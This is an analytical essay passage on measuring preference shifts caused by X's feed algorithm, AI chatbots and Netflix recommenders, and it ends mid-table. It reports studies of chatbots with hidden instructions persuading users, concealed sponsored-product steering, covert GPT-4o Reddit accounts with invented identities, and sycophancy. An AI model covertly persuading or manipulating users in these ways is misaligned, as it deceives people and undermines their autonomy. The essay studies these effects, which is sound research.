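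Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction, by 0.12 SD (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current political news. Switching it off changed the index by 0.02 SD, which was not distinguishable from zero. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party identification, so a study that measured only party identification would have missed the shift.

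The results for people who started on the algorithmic feed agree with the 2020 experiments. If Gauthier and colleagues had studied only that group, they too would have reported that the algorithm had no detectable political effect.

All the rows of the table are very similar except the one for the group that stayed on the chronological feed throughout. We would expect this pattern if the algorithm shifts people within weeks and the shift lasts. But only the feed people used during the experiment was randomly assigned. The first two rows can therefore be compared fairly with each other, as can the last two, but people in the first row may differ from those in the third for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

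### Checking the difference

One significant result and one null result do not by themselves show that two effects differ. The null could come from an estimate so imprecise that it is compatible with a full reversal. A proper test adds the two effects together. If switching off exactly undoes what switching on did, then

effect of switching on + effect of switching off = 0

Gauthier and colleagues describe this test in their methods and report it in the supplementary material. The published estimates also allow a rough version. The sum is 0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141 SD. The confidence interval and p-values imply standard errors, which measure the typical size of chance error, of about 0.043 for switching on and 0.023 for switching off. The standard error of the sum is then

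√(0.043² + 0.023²) ≈ 0.049

The sum is about 2.9 times its standard error. If switching the system off exactly reversed the effect of switching it on, chance would produce a sum at least this far from zero about four times in 1,000, so the asymmetry is probably real.

A small sample does not explain the null result for switching off. Three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as started without it, and the range for switching off is roughly −0.03 to 0.06 SD, which excludes anything close to a reversal of the 0.12 SD effect of switching on. The estimate for switching on is less certain because it is based on about 1,200 people, and the true effect could be a third of the published figure or nearly double it.

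Even a real asymmetry might be due more to differences between the two groups of users than to the direction of the switch. The algorithmic feed was the default, so users on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older and more likely to have a degree and to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on characteristics like these, and the asymmetry remained. But they acknowledge that they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

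The experiment also does not show what happens when people first encounter the algorithm, although the paper's abstract refers to "initial exposure". All the participants were already active on X, and many of those on the chronological feed had probably seen the default algorithmic feed before they left it. In *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of expert reactions from Science Media Centre Spain, the researcher Celia Díaz Catalán noted that the study provides no information about people new to the platform.

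### The accounts people kept following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations.

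At the end of the study, the researchers also collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those assigned to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off made no significant difference to whom people followed.

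People who switch the algorithm off still see posts from accounts they followed while it was on. To measure this effect, Gauthier and colleagues compared the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting with the chronological feeds that people assigned to the algorithm would have seen if they had switched back. The second group's feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. This difference did not exist before the experiment, so seven weeks with the algorithm had changed what people would see without it.

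This is good evidence that the algorithm's effects last after it is switched off, but the explanation has two gaps. Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the claim that people's opinions stay shifted combines evidence from people who gained the algorithm with evidence from others who lost it. The algorithm also changed both what people saw and whom they followed, so the experiment can't show how much of the change in opinion came through the new accounts. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from one researcher's university, presents the followed accounts as the explanation for the asymmetry, while the paper says only that they help explain it.

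The algorithm may not always shift users in the same political direction. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), a three-week audit of the same platform, also found less news in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, but that news was less extreme, slightly more reliable and less closely matched to users' own politics. The two studies measured different content, and X can change its algorithm at any time, so a shift found one summer may not appear the next.

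### Why stopping undoes so little

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) uses the language-learning app Duolingo to illustrate hysteresis, the persistence of an effect after its cause is gone. Suppose researchers test whether the app makes people more fluent by asking a random group of long-time users to stop for a week. At the end of the week, these people will speak the language about as well as those who continued, but it would be absurd to conclude that years of lessons had taught them nothing.

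The same reasoning can be written as a short formula. Let E be the shift that past use has caused. During the trial, people who stop lose a fraction f of that shift, while people who continue shift further by an amount g. The difference between the groups at the end is

measured effect = f × E + g

Suppose that two years of use has shifted people's preferences by 0.30 SD, that a month away undoes a tenth of this shift, and that another month of use would add 0.01 SD. The trial will measure 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.04 SD. This is the correct effect of stopping for a month, but it is less than a seventh of the effect of two years of use.

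A result near zero could therefore mean that the system never shifted anyone, or that it shifted people early on and left them at a new level that neither fades quickly nor rises further. The X experiment makes the second explanation more plausible than it seemed in 2023, but it doesn't show that this happened on Facebook. X's algorithm favoured one political side, and on a platform whose algorithm promoted both sides, the average shift might really have been zero. The 2020 experiments are still useful to anyone deciding whether to change a feed now, because they measured the effects of such a change over a few months.

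Withdrawal trials can also mislead if they end too soon. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of long-term smokers who stop for two weeks. They become irritable and gain weight, so a short trial could make smoking look good for mood and weight, although the health benefits of stopping appear much later. People who lose an assistant they rely on might similarly do worse work for a few weeks, and a trial that ended then would miss any skills they regained afterwards.

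Stopping does sometimes change opinions. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook altogether reduced political polarisation. In another, during the 2020 election, people who had left were less likely to report voting for Trump, although the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that leaving a platform has more effect than changing its feed because it also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. If so, a withdrawal trial misses less of a system's effect when it also removes everything the system has left in place.

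### What remains when someone stops using an assistant

Asking regular users to stop using an assistant for a month, then comparing their opinions with those of people who carried on, can miss a shift the assistant has already caused. Suppose that six months of one-sided answers have convinced the resident that the forest is degraded scrubland. A month without the assistant gives her no reason to think otherwise, so she will give the same answer as similar users who kept it, and the trial will show no effect.

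Trials that withdraw a system for a month will usually understate the effects of past use, because they detect only the part of a preference shift that fades during that month. The longer a shift lasts, the less of it fades in that time, so these trials are worst at detecting lasting shifts, which matter most.

Like beliefs, the notes that some assistants save about their users remain after the assistant is switched off. They resemble the accounts that people on X continued to follow, except that followed accounts keep supplying posts after the algorithm is off, while saved notes have no effect until the person uses the assistant again. The notes therefore matter little in a trial where people stop using the assistant completely. They could matter a great deal in a trial that moves people to a different model or changes how agreeable the assistant is, because notes written under the old version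 may still affect the new version's answers. Researchers could run such a trial with two treated groups, clearing the saved notes in one and keeping them in the other.

Habits persist after an assistant is switched off. After six months, the resident may have stopped reading the local paper or checking the original survey, and losing the assistant won't necessarily make her start again. She may ask another chatbot the same questions, so that the trial compares two assistants without the researchers realising it. Nyhan and colleagues checked for this kind of substitution in their Facebook study by asking people about the like-minded media they used elsewhere, and could rule out a change of more than 0.07 SD. Researchers testing an assistant should also ask participants about their use of other chatbots and AI answers in search engines.

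### Starting before the exposure does

A better trial would recruit people who have never used an assistant, give one to a random half of them, and measure both groups for as long as possible. This would capture the early weeks of use, when the shift on X occurred. But such people are hard to find. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that social media is now so common that no representative group of non-users exists. Assistants are becoming similarly common. Adults who have avoided chatbots are probably more wary of them than most, so the results might not apply to people who adopted them eagerly.

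Staggered access avoids some of this by giving everyone the system, but at different times. An employer introducing an assistant in twenty offices could choose the order by lottery, and researchers could compare offices that have it with offices still waiting. Every office eventually gets the tool, which makes the trial easier to justify. But the comparison lasts only until the final office gets access, so a shift that takes two years will not appear in a rollout that takes six months. The order also needs to be random. Researchers have used Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges to study its effect on mental health, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that a non-random rollout can mix the effect of the system with the effect of whatever determined who received it first.

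A holdout group can last much longer. Twitter randomly kept a group that included nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this group to show that the algorithm amplified posts by mainstream right politicians more than posts by mainstream left politicians in six of the seven countries studied. The study measured how widely posts spread, not what anyone believed, but a company that keeps such a group could also survey its members every few months.

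For assistants, the natural time to create a holdout is the launch of a feature such as memory. The company would survey the holdout and the other users before the launch and regularly afterwards. This is probably the most practical of these designs for existing users, since nobody has to give up a feature they already have. However, it measures only the effect of memory, not of the assistant both groups have used for years. It also requires the company's cooperation, unless the feature has a setting that outside researchers can pay people to change, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X.

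Spillover can affect a holdout too, and comparing individuals can miss changes in the population as a whole. For example, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that segregation of the political debate consistently fell in simulations of a chronological feed, even though Gauthier and colleagues had found no significant effect on individual polarisation.

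These designs can measure persistence only if some people later lose what they were given. A company could arrange this by randomly assigning users twice. At launch, it would give memory to half of the users in the trial. Six months later, it would randomly decide again, within each half, who has memory for the next six months. Comparing people who had memory and then lost it with people who never had it would measure how much of the effect remained. On X, this would have meant switching the algorithm on for some of the 1,206 users with chronological feeds, switching it off again after seven weeks, and asking the same questions a third time.

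## Persuasion in one conversation and in weeks of ordinary use

Seven weeks of X's algorithm moved people's political opinions by 0.12 SD. A chatbot that openly argues about a policy can move opinions on that policy roughly three times as far in a single conversation. But in an eight-week field experiment, a chatbot that argued against people's views only when the subject came up moved those views by 0.034 SD.

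Much of the gap probably comes from how people encounter the argument. Most persuasion experiments use forced exposure, in which researchers pay people to discuss a particular issue with a chatbot. In ordinary use, the user decides what to talk about, and the chatbot can influence an opinion only if the subject comes up. Forced-exposure experiments measure how strongly a conversation affects the people who have it, but not how many people would have it without being paid.

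### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models in more than 91,000 conversations with adults in the UK. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Some people instead read a 200-word message written by a model. With GPT-4o, the message moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. Across the two models tested this way, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than the message.

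This suggests that an assistant could influence people more than a post in a feed does, but a nine-minute conversation contains far more material than a 200-word message, so the advantage may not come from the dialogue. Other experiments found no advantage for conversation. Argyle et al. (2025) had GPT-4 try several approaches to changing Americans' views on immigration and schools. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports that neither customised messages nor deep conversations worked better than a single basic argument.

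Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared a chatbot with video. A chatbot arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition moved support for such policies by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher making the case moved it by 0.349. In another experiment, a chatbot did no better than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. Newer models seem to be more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that seven of them, tested on 19,145 people, outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

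The most demanding comparison for AI is with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had members of the public discuss one of ten UK policies by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, researched them in advance and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The effects below are relative to a chat with an AI about something non-political.

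| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points out of 100) | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was also better than canvassers at raising money. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the non-political chat, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The stakes were low, but the result extends the AI's advantage from stated opinions to actions.

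### Why the amount of information matters

The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Under these limits, the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

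The limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the difference may not be due to the claims alone. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, and the 2025 experiments also suggest that claims matter. In those experiments, models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

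Giving the models personal information helped much less, adding under one point with every method the researchers used. This is mildly reassuring about assistants that remember their users. However, the models received only each person's opinion on the issue, their reasons, and a few facts such as age and party, far less than an assistant could learn in months of conversation.

Users are unlikely to notice when the claims are false. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. The models could raise belief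 as well as lower it, and people who had heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more. Later corrections reversed the rise in belief. This is more encouraging than the results of switching off X's algorithm, but someone first has to know that a correction is needed.

An assistant can persuade people without saying anything false. In research from 2025, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But in the experiment behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of the chatbot's claims scored above the accuracy threshold, and most of the persuasion did not depend on inaccurate claims. An audit that only checks facts could therefore miss an assistant that persuades people by choosing which facts to mention.

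The 2025 experiments also provide evidence on whether training can produce a system that changes people. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's opinion. They then had the chatbot generate at least 12 replies at every turn and send the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The researchers selected directly for measured changes in opinion, unlike a company that trains on ratings or continued use. But the result shows that selecting replies for their effect on real people can work, whereas the earlier evidence came from simulated users.

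### How much of the shift lasts

An effect has to last to count as a preference shift. In the 2025 UK experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points over five weeks, so 57% remained. The effect of the teacher's video lasted about as well.

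The longest follow-up is from the comparison with expert persuaders. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The researchers also could not detect any effect on a new decision about donating.

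If the effect had kept shrinking as fast as it did in the first month of the 2025 experiments, only about 1% would have been left after five months, but the later follow-up found that 14% remained. Part of the shift may therefore disappear within weeks while the rest fades much more slowly, although the two sets of experiments used different models and issues.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect that had not faded after two weeks. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each person discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgment, and four with a control chatbot that talked about non-moral matters. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell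 from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings of the control acts fell from 5.58 to 5.38 over the same two weeks, about half a point less.

One weakness of the study is that people's first ratings determined the direction of persuasion. The chatbot argued for a lower rating if the first was above the midpoint of the scale, and for a higher one if it was below. But very high or low ratings tend to be closer to the middle the next time anyway, because some of them were extreme by chance. The control acts started near the middle, so they would drift less. Teng and colleagues report that their checks ruled out this drift as the explanation. But the sample was small, and the abstract's claim that the effect strengthened over two weeks rests on differences that were not statistically significant. The result is a good reason to run a larger trial that assigns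 the direction at random.

### When people argue back and when they don't

People may resist an AI less than they resist each other. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking with an AI and others with a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Participants who believed they were talking with an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many thought it had no real opinion to change. Participants may therefore have seen little point in arguing with it.

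This effect did not appear in the tuition experiment, where some chatbots presented themselves as human and others as AI. The difference in persuasion was 0.00 scale points, with a standard error of 0.033, which rules out an advantage of more than about a fifth of the chatbot's total effect. Perhaps people defend their views on immigration whoever they are talking to, but care less about winning an argument over exercise. Until one experiment tests both kinds of topic, it is safer to assume that the reluctance to argue occurs in some conversations with AI than that it occurs in general.

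People discount an AI they think is politically biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Attacks on ChatGPT's neutrality made it less persuasive. An assistant that kept contradicting a user's politics might likewise come to seem biased and lose some of its influence. Users would be less protected from an assistant that agrees with them, since people in the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues described the agreeable AI as objective about as often as the critical one.

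Hiding the intention to persuade can make persuasion less effective, because a chatbot that has to stay inconspicuous cannot push as hard. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested chatbots that recommended sponsored products. About 61% of people chose a sponsored product when the chatbot could persuade freely, and 55.5% did so when the researchers labelled the products and warned people about the promotion. The share fell to 40.7% when the chatbot was instructed to conceal its intent.

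The warning had no statistically significant effect in that experiment, while *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion. The two results are compatible if disclosure has a modest effect. Salvi and colleagues also offered people cash in place of the product, and those the chatbot had persuaded valued their choice at least as much as those who had chosen without persuasion. So a user's later satisfaction would not reveal that an assistant had steered the choice.

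### Influence without an argument

An assistant can also influence people by helping them with another task. If a writing assistant suggests words that favour one side of an issue, for example, the user may write a case for that side without having heard anyone argue for it. Teng and colleagues cite experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues, even when people knew about the bias in advance. A warning may help less here than against an argument, because the user has no claim to argue against and the text feels like their own.

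If an assistant keeps suggesting sentences about jobs while the resident writes her comment on the forest, the comment alone can't show whether her view has changed. Researchers would need to ask for her opinion later, when she isn't using the assistant, and compare it with the opinions of people who wrote with neutral suggestions or none.

Ordinary advice can change what people do while leaving their beliefs largely unchanged. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and gave a random subset up to five minutes to talk with an AI assistant about inflation and their own finances. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. But it left their uncertainty, explanations of inflation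 and understanding of economics largely as before, so a trial that measured only beliefs would have found almost no effect.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued quietly

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion under conditions much closer to normal use. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used the same kind of chatbot without those instructions. The third did the same, then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

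Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. An effect of 0.034 SD is hard to distinguish from zero with about a thousand people in each group. But groups of roughly that size would very probably have shown a much larger effect if stealth persuasion had moved attitudes as much as the overt conversation did.

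Chen and colleagues, drawing on the work of the political scientist John Zaller, divide persuasion into two steps: a person has to receive a message before they can accept it. Adding how much of the effect survives until the survey gives a simple product:

average shift = p × e × r

Here p is the share of users with whom the topic arises, e is the effect on those users, and r is the share of that effect still present when researchers measure it. A paid experiment with a survey straight after the conversation makes both p and r close to 1, so it measures e. The eight-week trial measured p × e × r.

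In the table, the numbers for quiet persuasion are invented, while the effect of the overt conversation is Kalla's.

| Situation | p | e | r | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet persuasion, topic seldom arises | 0.3 | 0.18 SD | 0.6 | 0.032 SD |
| Quiet persuasion, topic usually arises | 0.9 | 0.06 SD | 0.6 | 0.032 SD |
| One overt conversation, immediate survey | 1 | 0.36 SD | 1 | 0.36 SD |

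Both versions of quiet persuasion would produce nearly the effect that Kalla found. People who discuss the topic would end up about 0.11 SD from where they would otherwise have been if it seldom arises, but only 0.04 SD away if it usually does. We therefore can't tell from the average alone whether a chatbot has little influence or the topic rarely came up.

Researchers could use conversation logs to separate the two. They could take everyone who mentioned the policy at least once and compare those who had the stealth chatbot with those who had the ordinary one. This would estimate e × r among the people whom the persuasion could have reached. The two groups should be comparable because the chatbots should behave alike until a user first mentions the policy. Comparing people who mentioned the policy with people who did not would be wrong, because the first group probably cared more about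 it to begin with.

The gap is also wider because the overt conversation came after the period of ordinary use. Its effect probably had little time to fade before the final survey, while some of the stealth arguments may have been weeks old by then. If the overt effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the UK, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month. That is still four times the stealth effect, but the gap would be much smaller than the one measured.

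### What the eight-week result leaves open

The trial concerned one economic policy, which many people may rarely mention to a chatbot. On subjects that people regularly bring to an assistant, such as work or relationships, p could be close to 1. The 28-day ChatGPT trial by Shi and colleagues was closer to this second case because it assigned people the kind of topic to discuss. Those who discussed personal matters became more likely to choose an AI for such matters. The two trials measured different things, but together they suggest that weeks of use can shift a preference closely tied to what people use the assistant for.

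Kalla's chatbot also argued against what people already thought. An assistant that agrees too readily would instead make a user more certain or more extreme, and the user would have less reason to resist. The eight-week trial did not test this, although one agreeable conversation is enough to change how people judge their own part in a quarrel. A trial in which the chatbot argues against everyone's starting view can't measure this effect, because any strengthening of existing views would count as a failure to persuade.

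The trial measured an attitude to a policy, so it provides little evidence about tastes. Someone who gets hundreds of drafts in the same style may come to like that style even if the assistant never recommends it. In this case, p is close to 1 and the user has no claim to dispute. The experiments on political persuasion provide no estimate of e for this kind of influence.

An eight-week trial also can't establish what happens over years. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the resident discusses the forest with her assistant every week, each conversation moves her by 0.05 SD, and 90% of the accumulated shift survives from one week to the next. Just after the eighth conversation she has moved 0.28 SD, and if she continues she will approach 0.5 SD. If only half survives each week, she never moves more than 0.1 SD, and an eight-week trial would measure nearly all of the shift. This assumes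 that repeated conversations keep adding to the effect, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future research. People may instead stop responding to arguments they have heard before.

### The missing effects in elections and online

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive as experiments suggest, its effects would be visible outside them, and they are not. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost badly. Polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points, the opposite of what effective Republican persuasion would produce. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence campaigns that used ChatGPT covered five operations, and none had gained much of a real audience.

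Simon (2026) gives a similar explanation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, arguing that being persuasive is comparatively easy, while getting someone's attention is hard and changing an established opinion is harder. Tadepalli reports that only 1.7% of voters replied to AI text messages from one midterm campaign. Even if every reply had led to a lasting shift of 0.36 SD, the average shift across all the voters contacted would have been 0.006 SD. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, mentions an even lower rate, with only 73 of 8,000 people willing to discuss politics with an AI.

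The low reply rates are the best evidence here because they measure p directly. The election results are much weaker evidence. AI-generated advertisements are not conversations, many other things affect how people vote, and a four-point polling error would hide a one-point shift. OpenAI can report only the influence operations it detects, and the more successful covert ones may be harder to find. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, conversations with a chatbot also shifted participants by about 10 points during the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, but researchers had arranged those conversations, so the exposure was still forced.

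Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that real-world effects look small and gives real-world evidence more weight than experiments, but argues that experiments may understate what AI can do. Researchers from Zurich covertly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users for changing minds, while a separate OpenAI test had placed the same model at about the 78th. Part of the difference may come from deception that an ethical experiment could not allow, since the Reddit accounts invented identities such as a trauma counsellor.

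But the percentiles are not directly comparable. OpenAI asked people to rate how good the arguments were, and Chen and colleagues point out that such ratings rarely correlate with how much an argument changes minds. People on the forum had asked for opposing views, so the Reddit experiment is better evidence about e than about p, but it shows that people can be open to an AI's arguments without a researcher paying them to listen.

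Getting people's attention is harder for political campaigns and scammers than for the company behind an assistant, because hundreds of millions of people already start conversations with chatbots every week. But an assistant's influence on a particular opinion still depends on whether the subject comes up. Residents near the site may discuss the forest with an assistant every week, while other users never mention it. A survey of all the assistant's users could then find an average shift close to zero, even if the people who will decide about the development had changed their views a lot. A trial designed to detect this would recruit people who already ask an assistant about the subject and record how often they do.

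## Measuring tastes and judgment apart from clicks and approval

Even with the right participants, a trial needs a way to measure how they have changed. The easiest evidence to collect is what a platform already records, such as clicks, viewing time and ratings. But what people click on depends on what the system offers, and their ratings depend partly on expectations the system has created. Either can change while people's tastes stay the same, and neither measures how well people judge things on their own.

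### What viewing reveals about taste

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used viewing data from about two million American Netflix subscribers to estimate how much the recommender affects what people watch. Their model gives every title a score for each person on each day:

score = taste for the title + bonus if Netflix recommends it + chance

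A person is more likely to watch a title with a higher score. According to the model's estimates, recommending a title to an average user triples the probability that they watch it. A documentary could therefore gain a much larger audience without anyone coming to like documentaries more.

The largest figures in the paper come from simulations with this model, which predict that replacing Netflix's recommender with a list of the most popular titles would reduce engagement by 12%, and that recommending titles at random would reduce it by 16%. Zielnicki and colleagues also ran an experiment in which Netflix made some categories of title more prominent and others less so for five weeks, using eight groups of about a million users each. They used it to check the model's predictions of what people would watch instead, and the two agreed well, with a correlation of 0.86.

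The model is a good guide to what people choose over a few weeks, but it can't separate their tastes from the influence of past recommendations, because it infers those tastes from viewing histories that the recommendations helped to shape. If years of recommendations had given someone a liking for crime dramas, the model would treat that liking as the person's own. Zielnicki and colleagues avoid precise claims about how much users benefit from the recommender.

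A second Netflix experiment came closer to measuring liking. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 60-day holdout trial with 8,559,252 subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during the trial. The improvements raised viewing time by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%. Viewing also moved from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones.

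Aridor and colleagues used watch time and thumbs-up ratings to judge whether people liked these titles. People with the improved recommender gave 0.57% more positive ratings in total, but they gave one to a slightly smaller share of the titles they played. The share they watched for at least 30 minutes also fell slightly, while the shares they watched for at least 15 or 45 minutes did not detectably change. One explanation is that better recommendations led people to try titles they would otherwise have skipped, which lowered the average. When Aridor and colleagues tried to account for this, they could not tell whether the newly chosen titles suited people better or worse.

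A trial with more subscribers would have measured viewing more precisely, but it would not have made viewing a better measure of liking. People also choose things before they know whether they will enjoy them. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues point out in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022) that many one- and two-star reviews on Amazon come from confirmed buyers.

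### A predicted rating that changes the real one

A recommender system can also influence the ratings people give afterwards. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) showed in three laboratory experiments that these ratings move towards whatever prediction the system displays. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. An earlier version of the work, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), gives the figures. Participants gave all their ratings on a scale from one to five stars.

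In the first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known situation comedy. Some of them first saw a made-up rating, presented as a recommender's prediction of the rating they would give. People who saw a prediction of 4.5 stars rated the episode 3.48 on average, those who saw 1.5 stars rated it 2.78, and those who saw no prediction rated it 3.22. The high and low groups differed by 0.71 standard deviations.

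In the second experiment, a real recommender chose a show that each of 197 people had not seen and predicted their rating. The researchers showed some people the true prediction, raised it by 1.5 stars for others, lowered it by 1.5 for a third group, and hid it from the rest. Measured relative to the true predictions, ratings in the raised group were 0.52 stars (0.53 SD) higher than those in the lowered group. Seeing the true prediction rather than no prediction made no detectable difference to the average rating.

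In the third study, 61 people rated jokes while the researchers shifted the predicted ratings shown to them by between −1.5 and +1.5 stars. Each one-star shift moved people's own ratings by 0.35 stars on average. The effect was steady across the range, but some people followed the predictions closely and others not at all.

The displayed number probably affected how people reported their enjoyment more than the enjoyment itself. In the first experiment, some people saw the prediction only after the episode had finished, too late to affect their enjoyment. The gap between the high and low groups was 0.55 stars for them and 0.70 for those who saw the prediction beforehand, a difference that was not significant. People's trust in the recommender mattered more than when they saw the prediction. When the researchers described the recommender as an early version still being tested, the gap fell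 to 0.25 stars, too small to distinguish from chance.

This effect can hide prediction errors, because companies check their predictions against people's ratings. Suppose a recommender predicts ratings for a set of jokes that are 1.5 stars too high on average. If people ignored the displayed predictions, the company would measure the full error. But if ratings rise by 0.35 stars for every star of overestimation, as in the third experiment, they rise by about 0.53 stars, and the company measures an error of only 0.97. The company may then train the next version on the inflated ratings.

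Adomavicius and colleagues call this preference pollution. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, Adomavicius et al. (2019) tried seven ways of displaying predicted ratings, and none eliminated the effect. ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a summary of a talk on this research, reports that displayed recommendations also sway what people are willing to pay, so asking about money doesn't avoid the effect either.

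An assistant rarely displays a predicted star rating, but it may call a user's plan strong or a draft polished just before the interface prompts the user for a thumbs-up. These experiments did not test verbal praise. If praise has the same effect, the assistant's approval ratings would partly measure how highly it rated its own help.

Approval also depends on who is giving it. In laboratory experiments by Shi and colleagues, people chose whether to talk to an AI or a human stranger, but were then randomly assigned to one or the other. Among those who got the AI, people who had chosen it rated the conversation as more empathetic than people who had chosen a human. However, a separate language model rated the transcripts and scored the AI as equally empathetic towards both groups. If months of use make people fonder of AI, its ratings could rise even if its answers haven't improved.

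### A month of personal conversations

In their 28-day ChatGPT trial, Shi and colleagues asked people on the first and last days whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, rather than having them rate the chatbot's answers. People could tick one or more of four options: a chatbot, a human online, a human in person, or no preference. The table gives the share of each group that chose AI or any human.

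| Assigned topics | AI, day 1 | AI, day 28 | Human, day 1 | Human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
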